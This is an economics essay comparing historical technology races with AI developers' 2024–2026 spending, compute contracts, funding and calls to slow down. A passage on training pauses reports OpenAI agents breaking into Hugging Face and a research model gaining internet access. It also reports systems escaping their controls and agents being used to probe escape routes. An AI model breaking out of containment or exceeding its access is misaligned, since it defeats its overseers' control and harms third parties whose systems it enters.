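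Cockburn concludes that drug research offers many prizes instead of one. Squibb patented the compound behind the ACE inhibitor captopril in 1977, and rivals followed with at least eleven more ACE inhibitors. Patients respond differently to similar drugs, so a later one can still be useful and find buyers, although critics see these later drugs as wasteful copies.

These results are good evidence that the companies did not match each other's budgets from year to year, but weaker evidence against racing in general. In several staged models, a follower quits when it falls too far behind while the leader carries on, so their spending does not rise together. Cockburn accepts that this could explain the weak correlation. Companies also keep funding for a programme fairly steady for three to five years, so a slow response to a rival would be hard to detect. The study covers only drug discovery,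 and companies may compete differently in the clinical trials that follow.

### Followers in the disk-drive industry

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. They competed to store more data in the same space, which made it fairly easy to see who was ahead. Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more.

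Suppose the maker of the best drive has 60 percent of the market and two rivals have 20 percent each. Whoever first makes a better drive will have the 60 percent share. A follower would gain 40 percentage points by innovating. The leader would gain nothing if nobody else was going to innovate, but would avoid losing 40 points if a follower was about to succeed. The leader therefore has as much reason to innovate as a follower only if it is sure that a rival will otherwise overtake it.

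Lerner also accounted for technological opportunity, limits on firms' access to finance and the turnover of firms in the industry. The best sign that rivalry mattered is that the pattern was weaker where firms had less reason to watch each other, which was among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants.

Followers may innovate more than leaders because catching up is easier than leading. In the disk drive industry, knowledge often moved with employees. Former employees of existing drive makers founded about 40 firms over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all new entrants, according to a count cited in Franco and Filson's *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (2000). Seven of these firms descended from one company, Shugart. The paper models firms that learn by hiring researchers, who may leave with what they know. The model reproduces several of the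 industry's broad trends, even though no firm in it responds strategically to a rival.

Lerner's main result also concerns innovations, not spending. If followers can copy part of the leader's work, they may produce more improvements than the leader on a smaller budget. The result therefore does not directly contradict Grossman and Shapiro's model, in which leaders spend more than followers.

Distance from the leader seems to have mattered as well. According to Franco and Filson's summary of Lerner's findings, followers close to the leader tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. Models of staged races predict roughly this pattern. But firms with poor technology tend to fail in most industries, even without a race, so the exits alone are not strong evidence of one.

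The economist Mitsuru Igami studied why established hard disk drive makers adopted new technology more slowly than newcomers between 1981 and 1998. He estimated that at least 51 percent of the delay came from the established firms' reluctance to replace products they were already selling, which is the Arrow effect that also appears in Etro's model. This reluctance slowed them even though they had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to preempt them. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the industry's history, so it depends on the model describing the firms' choices correctly.

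*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, finds that leadership persisted in mature generations of the product. Small firms sold their innovations themselves when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed them to others in mature generations. This suggests that a small firm had its best chance of challenging the leader when the industry was moving to a new generation of drives.

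### Patents filed at almost the same time

Patent races are difficult to study from patents alone because the winner's patent does not show whether anyone else was trying to get it. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) identifies some of the losers through rejected patent applications. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If another firm applies for the same invention during that time, an examiner later rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application.

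Thompson and Kuhn searched about 4.2 million examination documents for rejections of this kind, using patents issued between 1998 and early 2012. In one case, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. The examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims because of the earlier application, but both companies eventually received patents.

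By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. In 2005, the share was about 16 percent in computing and 5 percent in biotechnology. Marx (2019), in *Comments on Ganglmar/Reimers, Kuhn/Thompson*, calls the overall figure high and asks how much two applications must overlap to count as a race. He suggests manually checking pairs that share only a few claims. However, Thompson and Kuhn show that the descriptions in paired applications are much more alike than those of other patents in the same class.

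Even applications for the same invention do not prove that the firms were racing. Two firms might see the same opportunity, work on it at their own pace and file within months of each other without knowing they had a rival. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge this in a footnote. They also reported in 2019 that firms in these races spend 9 percent more on research per employee than other firms with patents. Racing may have made them spend more, but a firm that does more research will also more often arrive at the same inventions as other firms.

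The method also misses every race in which the follower quits before filing. Thompson suggests in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving an area, since a firm could pay for expensive medical trials and still not get a patent. A low share of paired applications could therefore mean that firms rarely race, or that the follower usually quits before filing.

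Thompson and Kuhn treat the number of close finishes as evidence against models in which a tiny lead ends the race. But in those models each firm can see the other's progress. A firm that does not know it is behind has no reason to quit, so we would expect close finishes when firms work in secret.

Thompson and Kuhn studied the effect of winning a patent race by comparing firms that filed within six months of each other. They argue that luck largely decides who files first over such a short period. Winners and losers had similar revenue, assets and numbers of employees, and the 100 firms with the most patents won about half of their races.

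Winners of patent races cited their own patents in later applications 14 percent more than losers did, and the winners' later applications were worded more like the original patent. Thompson and Kuhn infer that winners did more research in the same area while losers looked for ways around the winner's patent. Citations measure research only indirectly, but a firm already knows about its own patents, so a difference in how often it cites them is more likely to reflect what it worked on next. The comparison leaves out losers who abandoned their applications. Thompson and Kuhn think this makes the estimate too low, because those losers probably had the weakest inventions.

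The research found no effect of winning or losing a single race on a firm's total research spending or profits. A large firm takes part in many races and wins about as many as it loses, so one result makes little difference. In most of the models, however, each firm has only one project and gets nothing if it loses.

In practice, losing was seldom that bad, even for a single project. Of the losers, 67 percent still received a patent, though narrower than they had asked for. The other third abandoned their applications, compared with 12 to 18 percent of winners, depending on which of the paper's figures you use.

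### Fibre-optic networks and the forecasts behind them

Firms racing for a market may also build equipment before they know which of them customers will choose. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US telephone markets to more competition. Over the next few years, old and new companies laid fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes. Simon Romero of the New York Times reported in June 2001 that companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. In September 2002, Yochi Dreazen of the Wall Street Journal cited an estimate that only 2.7 percent of installed fibre was in use.

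That percentage exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and getting the right to use the land, so it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. But the companies had clearly built more than they could sell. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, followed in July.

The BIS compares the AI boom with earlier booms and how they ended. However, we cannot infer from a bust why firms spent so much beforehand, because racing and shared over-optimism can lead them to build exactly the same equipment.

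| | Racing with accurate forecasts | Over-optimism without racing |
|---|---|---|
| What firms expect | Only one of three networks will survive, and it will earn 350 | Each of three networks will fill up and earn 120 |
| Expected profit for each firm | 17 | 20 |
| Total spending | 300 | 300 |
| What happens | One network is full and two are empty | All three networks are one-third full |
| Total earnings | 350 | 120 |

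In both cases, the firms spend 300 and two thirds of the capacity stands idle. If their forecasts are accurate, the winner earns enough to cover everyone's spending, but if they are all too optimistic, the industry as a whole loses money.

Over-optimism played a large part in the fibre boom. WorldCom's internet business spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. That same year, K. G. Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Better equipment also let each fibre carry much more traffic, which further reduced the need for new cable.

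The companies that avoided bankruptcy also did badly. Shares in Level 3 and Qwest lost more than 90 percent of their value. If forecasts in the race had been accurate, the survivors should have done well. But one case cannot rule out bad luck, since a sensible forecast can turn out to be wrong.

Racing probably still added to the spending. Even a company that doubted the traffic forecasts risked losing its customers if the forecasts were right and it had built too little. Shared optimism also made the prize look larger, and in the contest models, firms spend more when the prize is larger. Optimism and racing can therefore reinforce each other, and we cannot tell from the size of the glut how much each contributed.

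Other companies later used much of the fibre. Google began buying unused cable in the mid-2000s, and Level 3 took over Global Crossing's network in 2011. By then, many of the original investors had lost most of their money, but the boom had left cheap capacity for later internet services.

### Winning a patent and leading a market

A patent gives a race a definite finish. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Until 2013, US law nominally favoured the first to invent over the first to file, but Thompson and Kuhn cite a count of only seven disputes in the 2007 fiscal year in which the second firm to file won the patent. So for the claims that both firms want, being slightly late is nearly as bad as being years late. The classic patent-race models describe this situation, though most losers still keep some of what they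 invented.

A disk-drive maker with the best product had no such protection. A rival could take the lead whenever it brought out a better drive, and a firm that was behind could keep selling while it tried to catch up. The models of perpetual races fit this situation better.

The disk-drive evidence supports the prediction that followers compete harder when they are close to the leader, though we cannot tell how much of this comes from rivalry and how much from easier copying. It also supports the prediction that established firms hesitate to replace their own products. None of the field studies shows that a very small lead drives rivals out, but Thompson and Kuhn's method could not detect a race in which that happened.

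Cockburn and Henderson found no sign in their drug study that firms raise their budgets whenever their rivals do. They also doubt the most extreme models' prediction that competition uses up the whole value of the prize in drug research. They cannot say whether companies do too much research or too little, because they have no good measure of its value to society.

These findings may not apply to other industries. Lerner chose disk drives because racing would be unusually easy to detect there, so the effects of rivalry may be weaker or harder to see elsewhere. The drug companies had many projects and many possible prizes, so losing one prize to a rival mattered less. A company that had staked most of its money on a single market would have more reason to respond to a rival.

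## What AI developers have spent, and how they explain it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft tell investors how much they plan to spend on equipment and buildings each year, then revise the plan during the year. Their reports therefore show a series of spending decisions.

### Plans that grew during the year

The four companies' capital spending was $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Google first planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, and CIO Dive reported that it had raised this to $93 billion by the end of the year. The plans for 2026 also grew, as shown by these figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

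| Planned spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made the only cut, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Together, the four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

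These totals include a lot of spending outside the AI race. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud business, which also serves ordinary companies, and much of the rest went to its shops and warehouses. The totals also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power. Adding their contracts to the cloud companies' spending would count many of the same computers twice.

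### Training a model and serving its users

The estimated cost of training one model has risen even faster. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts the cost at about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025.

The next stage of this race does not always cost more than the last. OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because further training of a smaller model gave better results. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure covers the final training of the underlying model but not the earlier research, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend. In April 2024, Amodei had expected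 single training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, but all of Grogan's estimates are far lower.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough split between its spending on research and on serving customers. The table uses Tom's Hardware's calculations from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Anthropic's spending on computing, in billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
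|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Free access to its models (at most) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Total | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Anthropic's spending on customers a little more than doubled, while its spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold. The latter is the closest available measure of what the company spends on the race, although it includes employees using Claude, its AI model, for everyday work. It is many times the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5, which suggests that the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research.

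In 2025, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft. These figures come from accounts leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, which capefearadvisors summarises in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft in October 2025 and $38 billion from Amazon that November. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), OpenAI had signed contracts worth up to $730 billion by November 2026. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, as part of Stargate, and the site's totals imply that the Amazon contracts have grown to about $138 billion.

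Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this OpenAI could cancel. Its suppliers' public documents contain no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total. Anthropic had to disclose more because it was about to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware lists these terms among others.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
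| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, to 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum amounts even if it never switches the computers on, so these costs are largely sunk on the day it signs. The SpaceXAI contract is closer to a real option, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, the notice period would cost roughly $9 billion, a small part of what Anthropic would pay by staying to the end.

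By AIStockWire's count, about two thirds of the value of Anthropic's computing contracts is non-cancellable. Estimates of the company's total commitments range from $518 billion, in an early prospectus that Reuters saw, to $901 billion including future leases, in its November filing. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

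A developer with more capacity than it needs may be able to rent some of it out, as AIStockWire notes tenants of data centres often do. But it would get a poor price in a bust, and chips lose value quickly. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40 years. About 65 percent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment.

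### Where the money comes from

OpenAI raises money in rounds, so investors repeatedly decide whether to keep funding its part in the race. In February 2026, it announced a $110 billion round, which had grown to $122 billion by the end of March and valued the company at $852 billion. In the autumn, it tried to raise at least $30 billion more, then lowered its target to $15–20 billion as investors grew worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. It had received the first $11 billion by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

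Anthropic raised money well before it needed it. By the end of June, it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. But it can meet its commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors put in more.

Some of the largest investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. Amazon promised $50 billion in OpenAI's February funding round and the chip maker Nvidia promised $30 billion, and part of that money will return to them as sales. Grogan argues that this removes a normal check on spending, because an investor that sells computing power has little reason to tell a developer to use less of it. He wrote in March 2026 that this circular financing was collapsing. OpenAI's valuation has since risen by almost half, so that judgement was at least premature, but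 his argument about incentives does not depend on that judgement.

Established companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits. In January, *Financing the AI boom* predicted that they would have to turn to debt, and they have. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. In November, Oracle raised about $10 billion in debt and $10 billion in stock. Oracle said it then had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. That money includes credit from Oracle's suppliers.

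Lenders can also back out. In December 2025, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital pulled out of talks to finance a $10 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

### Developers that left and developers that returned

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues from Inflection AI, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept that June, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August. All three startups stopped trying to build the most capable general models. Each deal included a licence fee, and press reports at the time suggested that investors would get much or all of their money back. Leaving the race therefore cost them less than it would in a model where a firm that quits loses everything it has spent.

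Meta was behind too, but it spent more instead of leaving the race. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is more than three times the $39.2 billion it spent in 2024. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. In June, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI group. It released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In October, Meta told investors that Muse was still very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year.

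In the simplest staged models, a follower that far behind would have quit. Meta could pay for its return out of advertising profits, which none of the three startups had. These few cases suggest that whether a developer quits may depend as much on its access to money as on how far it trails the leader.

Elon Musk's xAI entered the race in 2023, long after OpenAI and Google, and narrowed the gap by spending heavily on very large data centres. It raised $20 billion in a funding round around the start of 2026 and then merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The merged company now rents computers to Anthropic, one of its rivals. In May, the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital, and the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic has the full capacity.

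SpaceXAI is still in the race. From early 2027, it can end the contract with 90 days' notice, as can Anthropic, so it can recover part of the cost of its data centres while keeping the option to use them itself later. None of the staged models includes a follower that funds its own investment in the race by renting equipment to the leader.

DeepSeek entered the race cheaply, but competing has become more expensive for it. Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that the company was close to raising $12 billion.

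### Why executives say they invest

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for any spare capacity. Even a company with no rivals would have that reason to build early.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has put more weight on timing. In an interview in September 2025, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but the greater risk was being unprepared if superintelligence arrived sooner than expected. Earlier that year, he had argued that Meta needed to spend heavily to secure its lead in AI, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. His reasoning is close to that in the preemption models.

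Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason in October 2026. He called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but the opportunity would not last that long. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. Jassy was describing customers' current demand for computing power, which would justify a larger budget whether or not anyone was about to win a final prize.

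All three were justifying spending they had already decided on, two of them to shareholders, so they probably emphasised the reasons that sound best.

### What they say about slowing down

Amodei and Hassabis spoke in favour of a joint pause at Davos in January 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the industry's pace and global cooperation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

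The first of these steps is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others to act. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as taking the same position in its October share filing. On this reading, Anthropic says that slowing down has to happen across the industry, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in such a filing, so this may overstate how much Anthropic fears falling behind. But the company was telling investors that it would not give up its competitive position unilaterally.

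On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation instead. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports both statements.

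A law would also avoid an antitrust problem. Antitrust law forbids companies from conspiring to restrict competition, and rivals that agree to offer customers less may break it. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, the Associated Press reported a lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). So developers might be unable to arrange a slowdown themselves, even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

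Critics suspect other motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules and startups can't. A developer could ask for the same law because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted protection from new competitors, so we have to judge developers' motives by what they did.

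### What they did

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous models. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change matches what Amodei had said at Davos, since a developer that can pause when it has a long lead may not be able to in a close race.

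Since then, developers have announced three notable pauses in training.

| Developer | What it paused | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Part of the training of its Astra model, and its largest planned training run | More than two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and its models were improving faster than it expected |
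| OpenAI, autumn | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| Anthropic, winter | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stricter safety standards, not an incident |

Altman said in August that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). Both times OpenAI paused training, it stopped after its own systems had escaped their controls and resumed after making repairs. It did not make either pause depend on what its rivals did. During the autumn pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research computers, then closed the ones they found (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Even a company with no competitors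 would have good reason to find and close these escape routes, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and lost customers.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. No incident preceded it and no rival had made a matching promise, so the company did slightly more than its share filing had led investors to expect. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

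The sacrifice may be modest, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion, and thezvi judged in the autumn that it had the best model on the market. If so, its policy allowed it to slow down.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to the November essay, thezvi accepts that Anthropic has sometimes done this, but not always, and says that setting an example of caution while leading the race still encourages others to race.

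The White House accord of 29 September has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Two months later, Congress had passed no law on the matter.

None of these steps noticeably reduced investment. Anthropic signed about $245 billion of new computing commitments after the end of June, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. A developer that stops training for six weeks can use its computers to serve customers, but it still owes its suppliers for the next several years. These contracts may make a long pause harder, because the developer needs the revenue from better models to pay for them.

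### Other reasons for the same spending

As in earlier technology races, companies may raise their budgets together because they all see the same growing demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic also says its customers want more than it can provide.

Some of this demand comes from the race itself. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's ledger, and Anthropic uses most of its computing power for research and its own work. A cloud company that builds a data centre for either developer is meeting a real order, but the developer may have placed it to keep up with a rival. The size of the cloud companies' order books therefore does not measure how much people want to use AI.

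Cheap capital made the spending easier, especially early in 2026. By the autumn, investors had become harder to please. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on 29 October, the day after it reported that it had spent more cash in the quarter than it took in. The four largest companies together had $62 billion left after capital spending in the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If cheap capital were the main cause of the spending, we would expect smaller plans for 2027, but the companies have promised larger ones. However, they had already signed many of the contracts. Alphabet alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, so it could not have cut its plans quickly even if it had wanted to.

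The companies may also share a mistaken forecast, as the builders of fibre-optic networks did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the announced data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important to AI progress, and think progress could plausibly slow before 2030. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI would have to earn $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the construction.

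To separate racing from these other causes, we would need to see one developer's plans change while demand and the cost of capital stayed the same. OpenAI's pauses came close to meeting these conditions, and a rival that was mainly racing might have slowed down or sped up in response. The other companies' spending plans hardly changed between July and October. But the pauses lasted weeks and a data centre takes a year or more to build, so even a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have had little reason to change its budget.

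## Whether AI development meets the models' conditions

Heavy spending is consistent with several kinds of race. In a patent race, one firm wins and the others stop, while in a perpetual race the lead changes hands and everyone keeps spending. Which of these AI development resembles depends on factors such as how customers divide their money among developers, how long a lead lasts and how much a follower must spend to catch up.

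### Whether one developer can take the whole market

AI developers have so far shared a growing market, whereas the losers of a winner-take-all race earn nothing. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied seven AI assistants in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, using app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025. The table shows the three they examined most closely, as of December 2025.

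| Assistant | Share of daily users | Yearly revenue per daily user | Share of monthly users who open it on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 78.5% | $9 | 43.5% |
| Gemini | 12.5% | $0.60 | 17% |
| Claude | 0.5% | $28 | 19.5% |

ChatGPT's share fell from 89 to 79 percent during the study, but its daily users more than tripled. Total use of the assistants grew after each of the 15 major launches the researchers tracked, by an average of 13.7 percent over 30 days. They conclude that the winner-takes-all view appears to be wrong for now, but warn that the companies may not all prosper once growth slows or investors become less generous.

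They do not claim that the launches caused the growth. In a market growing this fast, total use would probably have risen over almost any 30 days. A company that gained users after a rival's launch might have gained more without it, so launches may still take customers from rivals even when every company grows.

App-store data also leave out sales to businesses, which bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second. Anthropic had only half a percent of mobile users, but it expected almost as much revenue in that one quarter as OpenAI, which had the most popular assistant, received in all of 2025 ($13 billion).

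Users have become less concentrated on ChatGPT since the study ended. ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4 percent, against 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. These shares may not be comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, who counted daily users of mobile apps. But a series of US surveys in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* shows the same trend. The share of consumers who prefer ChatGPT fell 5.9 percentage points between February and July, to 33.7 percent.

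The best argument that one company could still take most of the market is that most people use only one assistant. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a report by the venture-capital firm a16z, found that for most of the year fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large developer's assistant. Only 9 percent of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products. The firm predicts a "winner take most" market. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, 82.4 percent of 388 active users had two or more assistants. Its respondents were unusually interested in technology, which probably explains much of the difference. Even among them, 71.9 percent had started with ChatGPT.

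People who use one assistant may still be willing to leave it. Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, says in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that millions of users moved towards Claude in late February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's total number of users stayed roughly flat because the publicity also attracted new ones. Leaving may become harder as assistants store more of a user's preferences and past conversations.

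Businesses can switch more easily, because changing the model their software uses may take only a change of settings. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this keeps developers from locking in customers, and that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. But many customers chose to pay about 22 times as much per token for the stronger model, so the cheaper models limited prices only loosely and being ahead was worth a lot.

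Firms that divide a market can spend as much as firms competing to win all of it. When two firms compete in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. If they instead divide the 100 in proportion to their spending, each firm can expect the same income as before at every level of spending, so each still spends 25. Spending falls only if some customers will never switch to a rival. If each firm has such customers worth 30, the two compete for the remaining 40 and spend 10 each.

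Sharing the market does change the follower's position, because even a small share gives it income while it is behind. It can therefore stay in a race that it would have to leave if only the winner earned income.

### How long a lead lasts

In models of preemption, a follower gives up because it expects the leader to stay ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

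However, this is a count of models, and a developer's new model can replace its own earlier one at the top. In Epoch AI's table of scores, seven models led in turn between August 2025 and mid-June 2026. Six were from OpenAI, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for about three weeks in November and December. OpenAI was therefore ahead for most of ten months, even though none of its models led for long. More frequent releases would shorten each model's time in the lead even if no rival caught up.

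The order is also uncertain when scores are close. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error several points wide. Some of the 17 changes may therefore reflect measurement error.

By September 2026, Anthropic led a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), followed by OpenAI and Meta. Meta had recovered to third place within 17 months of its disappointing Llama 4 release.

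*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measures the whole field instead of only the leader. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53 percent, and its lead over the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

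When progress gets harder, a leader's advantage can shrink even if the leader and the follower invest the same amount. Suppose a developer gains 10 points each time it doubles its total investment. If the leader has invested 100 and the follower 50, the leader is 10 points ahead. If each then invests another 50, their totals are 150 and 100, and the gap shrinks to about 6 points. To stay 10 points ahead, the leader has to invest twice as much as the follower.

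The ratings fit this explanation. A developer's new model tended to improve most in the areas where the developer had been furthest behind. Each extra 10 points of deficit went with about 4.8 points more improvement. Raman and colleagues found that measurement errors alone probably could not produce this pattern, but they do not claim that competition caused it. The gaps may also have narrowed partly because people who compare answers to everyday questions find it hard to notice improvements on difficult ones.

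Developers' models became closer in overall quality but still differed by task. Models from Google and Meta, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. Such differences help explain how several developers can keep customers at once.

Customers spread their use more widely too. Raman and colleagues also studied OpenRouter, a service through which software can reach many developers' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use there rose 2.7-fold. This measure would be four if four developers had equal shares, and lower if one of them dominated. But models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70 percent of use. A developer can do well on OpenRouter without leading, but not if it falls far behind.

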